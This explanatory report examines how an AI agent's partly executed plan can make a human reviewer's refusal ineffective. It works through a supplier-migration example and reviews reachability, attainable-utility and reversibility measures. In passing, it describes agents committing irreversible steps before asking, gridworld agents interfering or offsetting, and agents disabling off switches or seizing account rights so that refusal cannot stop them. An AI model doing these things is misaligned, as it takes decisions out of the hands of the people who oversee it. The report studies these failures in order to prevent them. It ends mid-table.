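# Measuring how much a partly executed AI plan limits a person's later choice

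## What it means for a request for approval to come too late

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using tools to do things like read files, send messages, fill in forms and make payments. People who give an agent a task often keep the final decision for themselves, so the agent does the preparatory work, then stops and asks a person to approve or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of ways to keep such agents safe, calls this runtime approval. It is the only category in the survey that pauses the agent to leave a decision to a person.

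Asking for approval works only if refusing still does roughly what it would have done at the start. By the time the agent asks, it may have signed a contract, told people about a date or deleted a file, so refusing would no longer return the person to where they began. A request for approval comes too late when, because of the steps already taken, refusing would do so much harm or restore so little of what was there that the person would approve even a plan that the review had shown to be bad. In this report, the reviewer is the person entitled to decide, and the partial plan is the set of steps the agent has carried out before asking. Foreclosure is how much less refusal can achieve because of those steps.

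Acting before asking is often harmless. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a survey that compares an agent that asks before adding a 15-minute review slot and a reminder to a calendar with one that adds them first and then tells the user. A user who objects to the additions afterwards can undo them in a few seconds. Other tasks are harder to stop partway through. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop in the middle of it. It says Claude should likewise ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because incomplete actions can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. The passage is about the agent's own doubts, but a reviewer who says "no" halfway through faces the same problem.

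### The supplier example

A manager asks an agent to prepare a move of the firm's records from supplier A to supplier B, and reserves the final decision. The agent's plan has six steps:

1. compare suppliers;
2. run a trial at B with copied current records;
3. announce the date of the move to staff;
4. sign a 12-month contract with B;
5. give notice to A;
6. delete the full history held at A.

Compared with staying at A, moving has a 0.6 probability of gaining the firm 15,000 euros and a 0.4 probability of losing it 10,000, for an expected gain of 5,000. Only the trial shows which outcome to expect, and the manager learns the result only when asked for approval. Steps 1 and 2 cost nothing to undo, undoing the announcement costs 500 euros, and getting out of the contract costs 6,000. The firm can withdraw its notice to A for free for 14 days, after which reversing it costs 10,000. The firm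 cannot undo the deletion.

Suppose the trial goes badly, so that going ahead would lose 10,000. The table shows the manager's position at each point where the agent might stop and ask for approval.

| Last step taken before asking | Total cost of going back to A (euros) | What the manager saves by refusing the bad move (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare suppliers | 0 | 10,000, but nobody yet knows that the move is bad |
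| 2. Run the trial | 0 | 10,000 |
| 3. Announce the date | 500 | 9,500 |
| 4. Sign with B | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| 5. Give notice to A, up to 14 days ago | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| 5. Give notice to A, more than 14 days ago | 16,500 | -6,500 |
| 6. Delete the history at A | 6,500 or 16,500, and the history is gone | 3,500 or -6,500, less whatever the history was worth |

A request can also come too early. A manager who has to decide after step 1 knows only the average, +5,000, and would sensibly approve a move that has a 40% chance of losing money.

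The manager's position gets 10,000 euros worse between the fourteenth and fifteenth days after notice, even though the agent does nothing in that time. From then on, approving the bad move loses 10,000 euros and refusing it loses 16,500, so a manager who knows that the move is a mistake should still approve it.

### Permission, possibility, and a refusal worth choosing

People who say that a reviewer "can still refuse" may mean any of three things, and the supplier example pulls them apart.

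They may mean that the reviewer has permission, in the sense that the agent will wait for an answer and obey it. Software can guarantee this fairly well. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, sends sensitive actions to an approval workflow. The run continues if the person approves, terminates if the person rejects, and terminates or holds if nobody answers in time. Termination prevents further steps but doesn't by itself undo earlier ones. If the run terminates after step 4, the firm is left with its records at A and a year's contract at B. Terminating after step 5 is worse, because the notice to A stays in effect and the firm will lose its old supplier unless somebody withdraws it. The manager has permission to refuse in every row of the table, including the last.

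Whether anyone can physically undo the steps is a separate question. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a cancellation fee for a booked ticket. For irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup, compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Zhai and colleagues argue that an irreversible step permanently shrinks the set of final outcomes within reach, and that better planning afterward does not help, because no planner can unsend an email. It does help to use better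 tools, such as ones with a built-in way to cancel, or to put the irreversible steps last in the plan.

The taxonomy is meant for cases where a user changes the instructions while the agent is working, but its classes fit a reviewer's refusal equally well. Comparing suppliers is idempotent. The trial is reversible, at least if B deletes its copies. The announcement and the contract are compensable, and the deletion is irreversible. Notice to A is harder to classify because it is reversible for 14 days and compensable afterwards. The taxonomy gives each action only one class, so a firm using it here would also have to record when an action's class changes.

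A person can be allowed and able to refuse, yet have no reasonable alternative to approving. On day 15 the manager may refuse, and the firm can go back to A with its history intact, but doing so would be foolish. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, takes a pair of cases from Serena Olsaretti that illustrate this problem. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die in the desert, so she stays. Wendy lives in a city inside a fence that she cannot pass, and stays because she likes it there. Olsaretti concludes that Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily, because she has no acceptable alternative, while Wendy is unfree but stays voluntarily. The manager's position on day 15 is like Daisy's, though much less severe.

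The degree of harm matters because, on Colburn's account, an alternative is unacceptable only if it brings serious harm that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear. Each alternative is judged on its own, whatever the others are like. A bill of 16,500 euros would not be harm of that kind for most firms. For approvals, a comparative test is more useful. An effective refusal is one the reviewer would still choose, at its present cost, if the review showed the plan to be bad. The manager can refuse effectively until the free withdrawal period ends, but not afterwards. This result depends on how bad the plan might turn out to be as well as on the steps taken. If the bad case were a loss of 20,000 euros, paying 16,500 to avoid it would still make sense on day 15.

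Colburn points out that people can't use an alternative they don't know about. In Colburn's example, a bank manager called Hilda opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She had an acceptable alternative but couldn't use it because she didn't know about it. Similarly, a manager who believes on day 10 that notice to A is final will think refusing costs 16,500 when it actually costs 6,500, and will approve the bad move. If an agent asks in time but misstates the cost of refusing, its request loses much of its purpose.

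European data protection law has a similar standard for consent. According to the European Commission, people consent freely to the use of their personal data only if they can refuse or withdraw without being at a disadvantage. Some online services charge a fee to users who turn down behavioural advertising, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advises that the fee must not be so high that it effectively inhibits a free choice. This law doesn't govern supplier contracts, but the two standards can still be compared. If "without disadvantage" is read literally, the agent would fail that standard as early as step 3, when refusing costs 500 euros. The Board's standard is closer to effective refusal, since it allows a fee unless the fee is high enough to effectively decide the choice.

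Theorists have long disagreed about whether a price reduces someone's freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Isaiah Berlin treated poverty as an inability rather than a constraint on liberty. Many later theorists disagree, pointing out that someone will stop a person who tries to leave a shop with a jacket they cannot pay for. Estimating foreclosure doesn't require settling this dispute, because the manager faces the same 16,500 under either description.

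### Asking before the irreversible step

The usual advice to people who build agents is to have them ask before doing anything irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit confirmation before an agent sends emails, deletes files or makes purchases. It also says an agent should escalate to a person if the chance of success is below a threshold, if the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions, or if the action costs more than the agent may spend alone.

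How much this rule helps the manager depends on which actions the firm puts in the set. If the set includes the guide's own examples, the agent would pause at step 3, because the announcement to staff is an email. That is early enough, though the manager might be asked only about an email and not about the move. If the firm instead includes only actions whose effects nothing can remedy, and the contract is within the agent's spending limit, the agent can go further without asking. It can send the announcement because a correction costs 500, sign the contract because the firm can pay to get out of it, and give notice because withdrawing it is free. It first asks the manager just before step 6. This follows the instruction to ask before the irreversible step, but if more than 14 days have passed since notice, the request comes too late because refusal is no longer worth choosing.

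Firms have a reason to keep the set of actions that need approval small. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that with too many prompts, users develop "approval fatigue" and click approve by reflex, while with too few, agents do irreversible damage. It proposes sorting each action by reversibility and impact and sending only the doubtful ones to a person. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when an agent should ask, also considers each action separately. The instructions in all 15,900 of its trials tell the model to continue without a person if the action is internal, reversible, free, of normal privilege, well supported by current evidence and high-confidence, even at a point of commitment. These criteria are sensible for a single action, but they don't cover the combined effect of several, which is the source of the manager's trouble.

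### States, actions, policies and goals

To estimate that sum in a general way takes four terms from the theory of decision-making.

A *state* is how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. For the firm, it includes which supplier holds which records, which contracts are in force, what the staff have heard, and how many days have passed since notice. Without the number of days, the two rows for step 5 in the table would describe the same state, although they differ by 10,000 euros.

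An *action* is anything an agent or a person can do in a state, including doing nothing, and it may lead to a new state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The world can still change during that step, as it does while the notice runs.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state that might come up. "Run the trial, ask the manager, and sign with B only if the manager agrees" is a policy because it covers either answer from the manager, while the six-step plan is only a list.

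In the simplest version, a *goal* is a set of states. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines it as the states in which a person would have what they want. Step 6 makes the goal "the firm has its full history" unreachable but doesn't affect the goal "the firm pays only one supplier". Other researchers use a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, so that someone can achieve a goal more or less well.

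### Three families of measure

Reachability describes whether someone can get from the present state to a given one, how likely they are to succeed, and how soon they could do it. For the manager, this means whether the firm can still return to A with its records complete. Attainable utility is the best result someone can still achieve for a given goal, such as how low the firm could now keep its costs. Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open, especially when more information is coming. Here, it is the value of waiting to sign until the manager has seen the trial.

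Krakovna and colleagues wanted to stop learning agents from causing needless side effects. None of these measures was designed to time a request for approval. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs, so they subtract a penalty for lost reachability from the agent's reward and let a large enough reward outweigh it. Likewise, the manager may want the records at A deleted in the end, and the only objection is to deleting them before the manager has decided.

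Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed attainable utility for cases where designers give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, "correction is futile" even if the designers fix the reward at once. The manager's situation after step 6 is close to this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since adapted the method to the oversight of AI systems, adjusting the strength of the penalty as the agent runs. Option value comes from economics. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government can clear now or keep until it knows more about the forest's value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, applies the same reasoning to investments that a firm cannot recover.

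The two measures from AI research are penalties that steer an agent while it acts, but the manager needs an estimate when asked for approval. Heitzig and Potham point out that both measures also take the agent's perspective, which is one reason they propose a measure of human power instead. For example, an agent with access to the firm's accounts might easily be able to buy out a contract that the manager has no authority to cancel. The economists' forest example has a single decision-maker who waits, learns and then chooses, whereas in the supplier example the agent controls the timing and the manager learns nothing until the agent asks.

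## Comparing what could be reached before the plan began with what can be reached now

Foreclosure is a loss, so anyone who estimates it has to compare two situations. One is the situation the reviewer is in now, and the other is the baseline, such as the world had the agent done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure the gap, because each can go wrong in its own way. The gap sets the size of their penalty, so the agent's reward at every step is:

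total reward = task reward − β × gap

β sets how heavily the gap counts. The manager in the supplier example doesn't need a penalty but still has to make the same two choices.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which is how things stood when the agent began. For the manager, that is a firm with all its records at A and no contract with B. But the world changes whether or not the agent does anything. If A raises its prices during the trial, comparing the result with the starting state wrongly attributes the rise to the agent. An agent that loses reward for such changes also has a reason to prevent them, even when it should leave them alone. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

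The *inaction baseline* is how things would stand today if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, A's price rise appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. But once the agent does something useful, the world differs from the baseline from then on, and the agent may be able to reduce its penalty by undoing its own work (*offsetting*).

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the same earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one. Each action counts once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later.

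### Reachability as a number

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, N is the number of time steps that policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the best route takes ten steps, reachability is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If there is no route, reachability is 0. Setting γ to 1 gives *undiscounted* reachability, which is the highest probability of ever getting to y.

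There are two ways to turn this into a gap between the present state s and the baseline state b. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

*Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states y:

relative reachability = average over y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The "max" means only losses count. Another version takes the absolute difference, so gains count too. Krakovna and colleagues also tested attainable utility, which replaces the list of states with a list of goals.

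Unreachability has a weakness called insensitivity to magnitude. If the agent deletes the full history at A, the firm can't return to its starting state, so undiscounted unreachability goes from 0 to 1. It would also go to 1 if the agent deleted one old invoice. Relative reachability distinguishes the two cases because losing the full history makes many more states unreachable than losing one invoice.

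### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts and stopped exploring at random for the last 1,000. Each result is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the test was meant to expose.

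In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. Agents with the starting-state baseline and a penalty on relative reachability took the dish off the belt and scored 0, because once the person eats it, every state that contains it is out of reach. Agents with a penalty on unreachability left the dish alone, but only because they couldn't return to the starting state whatever they did, so their penalty was always at its maximum.

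In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and discounting, agents with a relative reachability penalty took the vase off, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so letting it break removed the difference from the baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this if the penalty counted only losses of reachability. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off causes no such loss and leaves no penalty to offset.

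In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one by pushing it aside to where it can still be moved. Even after the longer route, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and agents penalized for unreachability took the short route with all three baselines.

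| World and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | passes | passes | passes |
| Sushi, relative reachability | fails (interference) | passes | passes |
| Vase, unreachability | passes | fails if discounted (offsetting) | passes |
| Vase, relative reachability, losses only | passes | fails if discounted (offsetting) | passes |
| Box, unreachability | fails (magnitude) | fails (magnitude) | fails (magnitude) |
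| Box, relative reachability | passes | passes | passes |

The failures here are stronger evidence than the passes. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best true performance, measured by a score the agent never saw. They also had a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. A firm has neither advantage, so a combination that failed here is unlikely to work for it, and even one that passed may fail.

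In another of their tests, which bears directly on refusal, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline had passed in all three worlds above when only losses counted, but here agents with that penalty disabled the switch. Disabling the switch lets an agent reach more states than it could if it were stopped, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize doing so. Agents with a penalty on gains as well left the switch alone, though such a penalty also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes people want.

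### Which baseline suits an approval

The stepwise baseline did best in the gridworlds, but it is a poor choice for approvals because it compares each action only with the moment before. In the supplier example, each step before the deletion adds at most 6,000 euros to the cost of refusal on the day the agent takes it, so a firm that intervenes only when a step adds more than 7,000 euros would allow them all.

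The stepwise baseline also misses the end of the free withdrawal period, which adds another 10,000 euros on the fifteenth day after notice. The agent's last action before that was to wait, and it also waits in the baseline, so the two situations are identical and the gap is 0.

Inaction rollouts, which project what happens from a given moment if the agent takes no further action, are the standard way to account for delayed effects. When the agent gives notice, the firm can compare a future in which the agent then does nothing with one in which it never gives notice. From day 15 onwards, going back to A costs 10,000 euros more in the first future, so the firm can see the problem two weeks before it happens.

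How much of the 10,000 euros the comparison shows depends on how the firm combines the days. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later date, so a comparison ten days ahead would show none of it and one 20 days ahead would show all of it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later dates, giving the date k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. The days from the fifteenth onwards have a combined weight of γ^15. If γ is 0.99 per day, that weight is 0.86, and the rollout shows an extra cost of about 8,600 euros. If γ is 0.9, it shows only about 2,100. A firm that uses this method for contracts with long notice periods needs a γ very close to 1.

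Rollouts don't fully fix the stepwise baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout from the moment the agent opens the door includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for opening it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead.

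The notice to A is like the open door. If the manager still hasn't answered after 13 days, the agent should withdraw the notice, even if it has to give notice again later. On day 13, withdrawing and waiting both score 0 under a stepwise baseline that counts only losses, but withdrawing scores better under a baseline that runs from the start, because withdrawing prevents a loss of 10,000 euros.

Withdrawing the notice is a kind of offsetting, which was a fault in the Vase world. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is bad when it undoes the purpose of the task and can be good when it undoes something that was only a means to that purpose. The purpose of the Vase task was to keep the vase safe, so offsetting was bad there. Before approval, the notice is only preparation, so withdrawing it restores a choice the manager had reserved.

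### Starting the baseline at the last real consent

The start of the task may be too early for the baseline. Suppose the manager sees the trial results, agrees to sign with B, and reserves only the decision whether to leave A. The manager has then accepted the 6,000 euros it costs to get out of the contract. If the firm counts that cost as foreclosure at the next request, it blames the agent for the manager's decision.

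It is better to start the inaction baseline at the manager's last real consent, which is the last time they knew what they were approving and could have refused effectively. Everything the agent has done since then is counted together, so it can't make the total look smaller by splitting a large commitment into several small ones. The manager also doesn't have to reopen settled questions.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as real consent. If any click on "approve" resets the baseline, a manager who approves the announcement as a routine email, without being told that it commits the firm to a date, removes all earlier losses of choice from the measurement. With enough such prompts, the baseline becomes stepwise. The firm can limit this problem by resetting the baseline only for the steps that the prompt described, which requires a record of what the manager was told each time.

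A baseline far in the past also requires more guesswork about what would have happened since. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of ways to limit an agent's effects on the world, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that an agent acting on the comparison may do severe harm by reversing changes from long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. If the staff have worked with B for six months, the gap from the baseline may still accurately measure how much the agent's steps have limited the firm's choices, but it is not a reason to move everyone back. If the manager only reads the estimate, I don't expect this danger to outweigh the benefit of counting all the steps together.

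### When doing nothing is a bad default

An inaction baseline works only as well as its definition of doing nothing, an objection Krakovna and colleagues raise to their own method. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

An agent's inaction can also harm a firm. Suppose the contract with A needs renewing every June, and the manager has handed renewals over to the agent. If the agent does nothing, the contract ends and A deletes the firm's records. Compared with that outcome, deleting the records in May does almost no harm, so the estimate of foreclosure will be close to 0 when it should be high.

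Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that one is hard to define without reference to a particular task. They also mention Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, in which inaction means that nobody ever switched the agent on. That works well for the renewal, since a manager without an agent would have renewed the contract personally. A firm's problem is also easier than the researchers' because it needs a default for only one task at a time. The manager can write "renew with A on the current terms" into the instructions before the agent begins.

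### The supplier example with four outcomes

Suppose the manager cares about four outcomes:

- staying with A, with the full history;
- moving to B;
- moving to a third supplier;
- running A and B side by side, with the full history still at A.

Moving to B or to a third supplier requires only the current records. The firm can reach all four outcomes at the baseline. The table treats each outcome as a single state and shows how much the agent's steps add to the cost of reaching it. The last two columns give undiscounted relative reachability, first with no cost limit and then counting an outcome as reachable only if the extra cost is at most 10,000 euros.

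| Last step taken | Stay with A | Move to B | Third supplier | A and B together | Relative reachability, any cost | Relative reachability, up to 10,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Run the trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Announce the date | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Sign with B | 6,500 | 0 | 6,500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Give notice, up to 14 days ago | 6,500 | 0 | 6,500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
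| 5. Give notice, more than 14 days ago | 16,500 | 0 | 6,500 | 10,500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6. Then delete the history at A | impossible | 0 | 6,500 | impossible | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no limit on cost, relative reachability stays at 0 through step 5, because the firm can still reach every outcome if it pays enough. At step 6 the firm can no longer reach two of the four outcomes, so the average rises to (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 0.5. Refusal stopped being effective earlier, on day 15, so a firm that waits to ask until just before this number rises will be too late.

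With discounting, the number changes earlier, but it responds to delay, not to price. Suppose a time step is one day, γ is 0.99, and A needs 30 days to restore a contract after the notice period. The reachability of staying with A then falls from 1 to 0.74, which adds about 0.07 to the average fall across the four outcomes. If A would restore the contract the same day for 10,000 euros, the fall disappears, although the manager is no better off financially.

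### Adding the cost of getting back

Krakovna and colleagues recognise that a state can be one step away even if that step is very costly. They suggest adding a term for such costs but don't work one out. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) provide something close to it in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*. They call an action reversible within a budget k if some way of undoing it costs no more than k.

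Their example is an agent that shops online, where every action costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total is at least 12. That total has no upper limit, because the item may go out of stock while the agent is putting it back in the cart, and then the agent has to search again, perhaps many times.

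Canonaco and colleagues define a weak budget as a limit on the cost of the cheapest way back to an earlier state, and a strong budget as a limit on the cost in the worst case. They suggest that an agent should consider asking a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget. The table is based on the assumption that A will always restore the contract for 10,000 euros. If A can refuse, that figure is only a weak budget, and the manager could pay to get out of the contract with B and still have no supplier.

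The last column of the table uses a budget of 10,000 euros, the amount the bad move would lose. The number now rises on day 15, when refusal stops being effective. This is an improvement, but it depends heavily on the budget. With 5,000 euros, the number reaches 0.5 as soon as the agent signs with B. With 20,000, it stays at 0 until the deletion. With 11,000, the firm could still afford to run A and B side by side on day 15, and the number would be 0.25.

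The budget version also fails to show the change at step 6, because both outcomes that depend on A were already too expensive. Reporting both columns is worthwhile because a manager who looked only at the last one couldn't tell a contract that the firm could restore for 16,500 euros from an archive that nobody can restore at any price.

The firm must also apply the budget to the partial plan as a whole. Canonaco and colleagues test one action at a time. With a limit of 10,000 euros per action, steps 3, 4 and 5 would each pass, but undoing all three costs up to 16,500 euros. The stepwise baseline fails because costs accumulate in the same way.

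### Weighting the outcomes

The other fix that Krakovna and colleagues propose is to weight each state, since people care about reaching some states much more than others. Suppose the manager gives staying with A a weight of 0.7 and each of the other outcomes 0.1. The deletion then scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, which better reflects what the firm has lost. But weighting doesn't make the loss show up any earlier. With no limit on cost, the score is still 0 through step 5, because each weight is multiplied by a loss of 0.

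Weights do help with a different problem, which is that the average depends on how the firm lists the outcomes. If the firm lists ten possible third suppliers separately, there are 13 outcomes, and deleting the archive rules out only two of them. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.15, although the same archive is lost. If the firm gives the ten suppliers a combined weight of one quarter, and each of the other three outcomes one quarter, the score returns to 0.5.

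Krakovna and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the weights from human feedback. When a manager uses the score to decide whether to approve a plan, it seems safer for the manager to set the weights before the agent starts. Otherwise the agent could get a low score, and so win approval, by choosing weights that favour the outcomes it has left open.

### Searching for a way back

Classical planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state to a goal. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) studies how to find a reverse plan, a second sequence that returns an agent to the state it was in before it carried out the first. This separates the sequences that an agent can undo from "committed choices".

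A firm could run this search before each step and ask for approval before the first step that has no reverse plan. In the supplier example, that is again step 6, so the search alone doesn't correct the timing of the request. But it does produce a list of things to do. After step 5, the reverse plan is to either withdraw the notice or pay A to restore the contract, pay B to cancel, correct the announcement, and have B delete its copies of the records. The manager can check each item and its price, which is much harder to do with a score of 0.5.

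Requiring an exact return to the earlier state is too strict for most purposes, because even paying for a postage stamp or letting a day pass leaves a firm in a different state. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues propose a looser test called rectifiability, which requires only that the agent can reach a state at least as good as the old one. In one of their examples, someone has rewound a film. No action can make that untrue, but an agent can reset the counter, and nothing else of value has changed.

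Rectifiability can miss a loss when a step creates an obligation. In the planning problems that Daum and colleagues consider, adding a true fact to a state never makes it worse, because no goal or action requires a fact to be false. If the firm's description includes the fact "has a contract with B", signing the contract only adds a fact, so it counts as no loss. To count the loss, the firm would have to describe the state in terms of what it is free to do, for example "can sign with another supplier without paying twice", which becomes false when it signs with B.

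Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) applied this kind of search to cloud computing, where an administrator who deletes a virtual disk by mistake loses everything on it. Their prototype, described in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, checks how far each operation can be undone and warns the user before an irreversible one. If every operation in a set passes the check, the user can undo any sequence of them, and the system works out the steps.

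Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where several of the team worked, describe a system that replaces any operation that fails the check with a "pseudo-do" operation, and makes the real change only when the user gives a "commit" command. This would suit step 6 very well, because the agent could mark the history at A for deletion and leave it there until the manager approves. It wouldn't help with the notice, because once A has received it, the 14 days run regardless of what the firm's software does.

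### Working backwards from the deadline

Engineers who use control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and robots, instead ask from which states a controller can still keep the system safe. These states form a *safe set*, and an agent that stays inside it never passes the point of no return. To find the set, an engineer lists the states that are acceptable in themselves, then removes any from which no available action is certain to lead to a state on the list. Removing one state may leave another without a safe next step, so the engineer repeats the process until the list stops shrinking.

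For the manager, a state is acceptable if refusing costs no more than 10,000 euros, which is true up to day 14 after notice. Suppose A takes two days to process a withdrawal. A withdrawal sent on day 13 or 14 would arrive too late, even though refusing on those days still looks affordable, so the last day to refuse is day 12. If the manager may need three days to answer, the agent has to ask by day 9.

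A safe set shows the deadline for preventing a loss, which neither a score nor a rollout does. A rollout from day 12 shows that the cost will jump on day 15 if the agent does nothing, but not when the last chance to prevent it will be. However, because a state is either inside a safe set or outside it, the set doesn't show how much the firm loses by missing the deadline. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues object that safe regions tend to be specific to one task and to need a lot of human input. This is a serious drawback for a general-purpose agent, but less so for a manager with a single decision to protect.

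### How much computing this takes

A spreadsheet is enough for the supplier plan, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe them. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and computing exact relative reachability means comparing every pair, which takes about a trillion comparisons. Safe sets have the same problem. If each quantity can take 100 values, three quantities give a million states and six give a trillion.

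Even small worlds can be too large for exact methods. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues ran out of memory on a gridworld with three boxes and three coins, so they used a neural network to approximate the calculation. Agents trained that way still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for agents with no penalty.

Searching for a reverse plan avoids listing every state in advance, but it is also hard in the worst case. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that if reverse plans can be any length, checking whether one exists is at least as hard as planning itself. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to actions with uncertain results in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*. Checking whether a way back might work is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable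 with a reasonable amount of memory. Checking whether a way back is guaranteed to work is EXPTIME-complete, so any method's running time grows exponentially in the worst case. For general templates such as "sign with supplier X", where X could be anyone, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, and building a library of reverse plans in advance, as Eiter and colleagues do, can in some cases make the search during a task very fast. Canonaco and colleagues tried faster, incomplete tests on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a possible way back for 900 of them and proved 158 irreversible, but could not classify the other 813. Of the 900, only 383 had a guaranteed way back with a known limit on the effort it would take. These were artificial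 problems with complete written rules, which a firm dealing with suppliers and staff doesn't have. An agent that uses such tests will often get no answer, and it should treat "unknown" as a reason to ask the manager before going on.

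## Measuring what the reviewer, rather than the agent, can still achieve

An outcome that is still achievable may depend on the agent's help. Ten days after giving notice to A, the firm can still withdraw the notice for free. But suppose A accepts withdrawals only through an online account that the agent set up, and the agent holds the password. A manager who refuses the plan must then rely on the agent to undo its own work or find another way into the account.

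### Attainable utility preservation

Designers may not state the right goal correctly until later. To protect that goal in the meantime, Turner and colleagues give the agent an *auxiliary set* of extra goals, each with its own reward function. The agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue those goals. The set doesn't have to include the right goal, because protecting many goals tends to protect the unknown one too. For example, an agent that breaks a machine becomes worse at almost every task that uses the machine.

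Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward for goal i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal i as well as possible. The action ∅ is doing nothing.

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a fraction of everything the agent could achieve by waiting. Designers set λ higher the less they trust the task reward. If the auxiliary goals for the supplier plan are the manager's four outcomes, each worth 1, the scale is 4 because the agent can bring about all four before the deletion. Deleting the history leaves the agent unable to bring about two of them, so the penalty is 2 and the fraction is 0.5. Relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues show is a special case of their method, also gives 0.5.

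The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. As with relative reachability, a penalty on losses alone would not stop an agent from disabling its off switch. It also would not stop an agent from giving itself administrator rights over the firm's account at A so that a refusal could no longer lock it out.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a passing person, disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the run, putting a rescued vase back on the belt to break, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it never saw the penalty.

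| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
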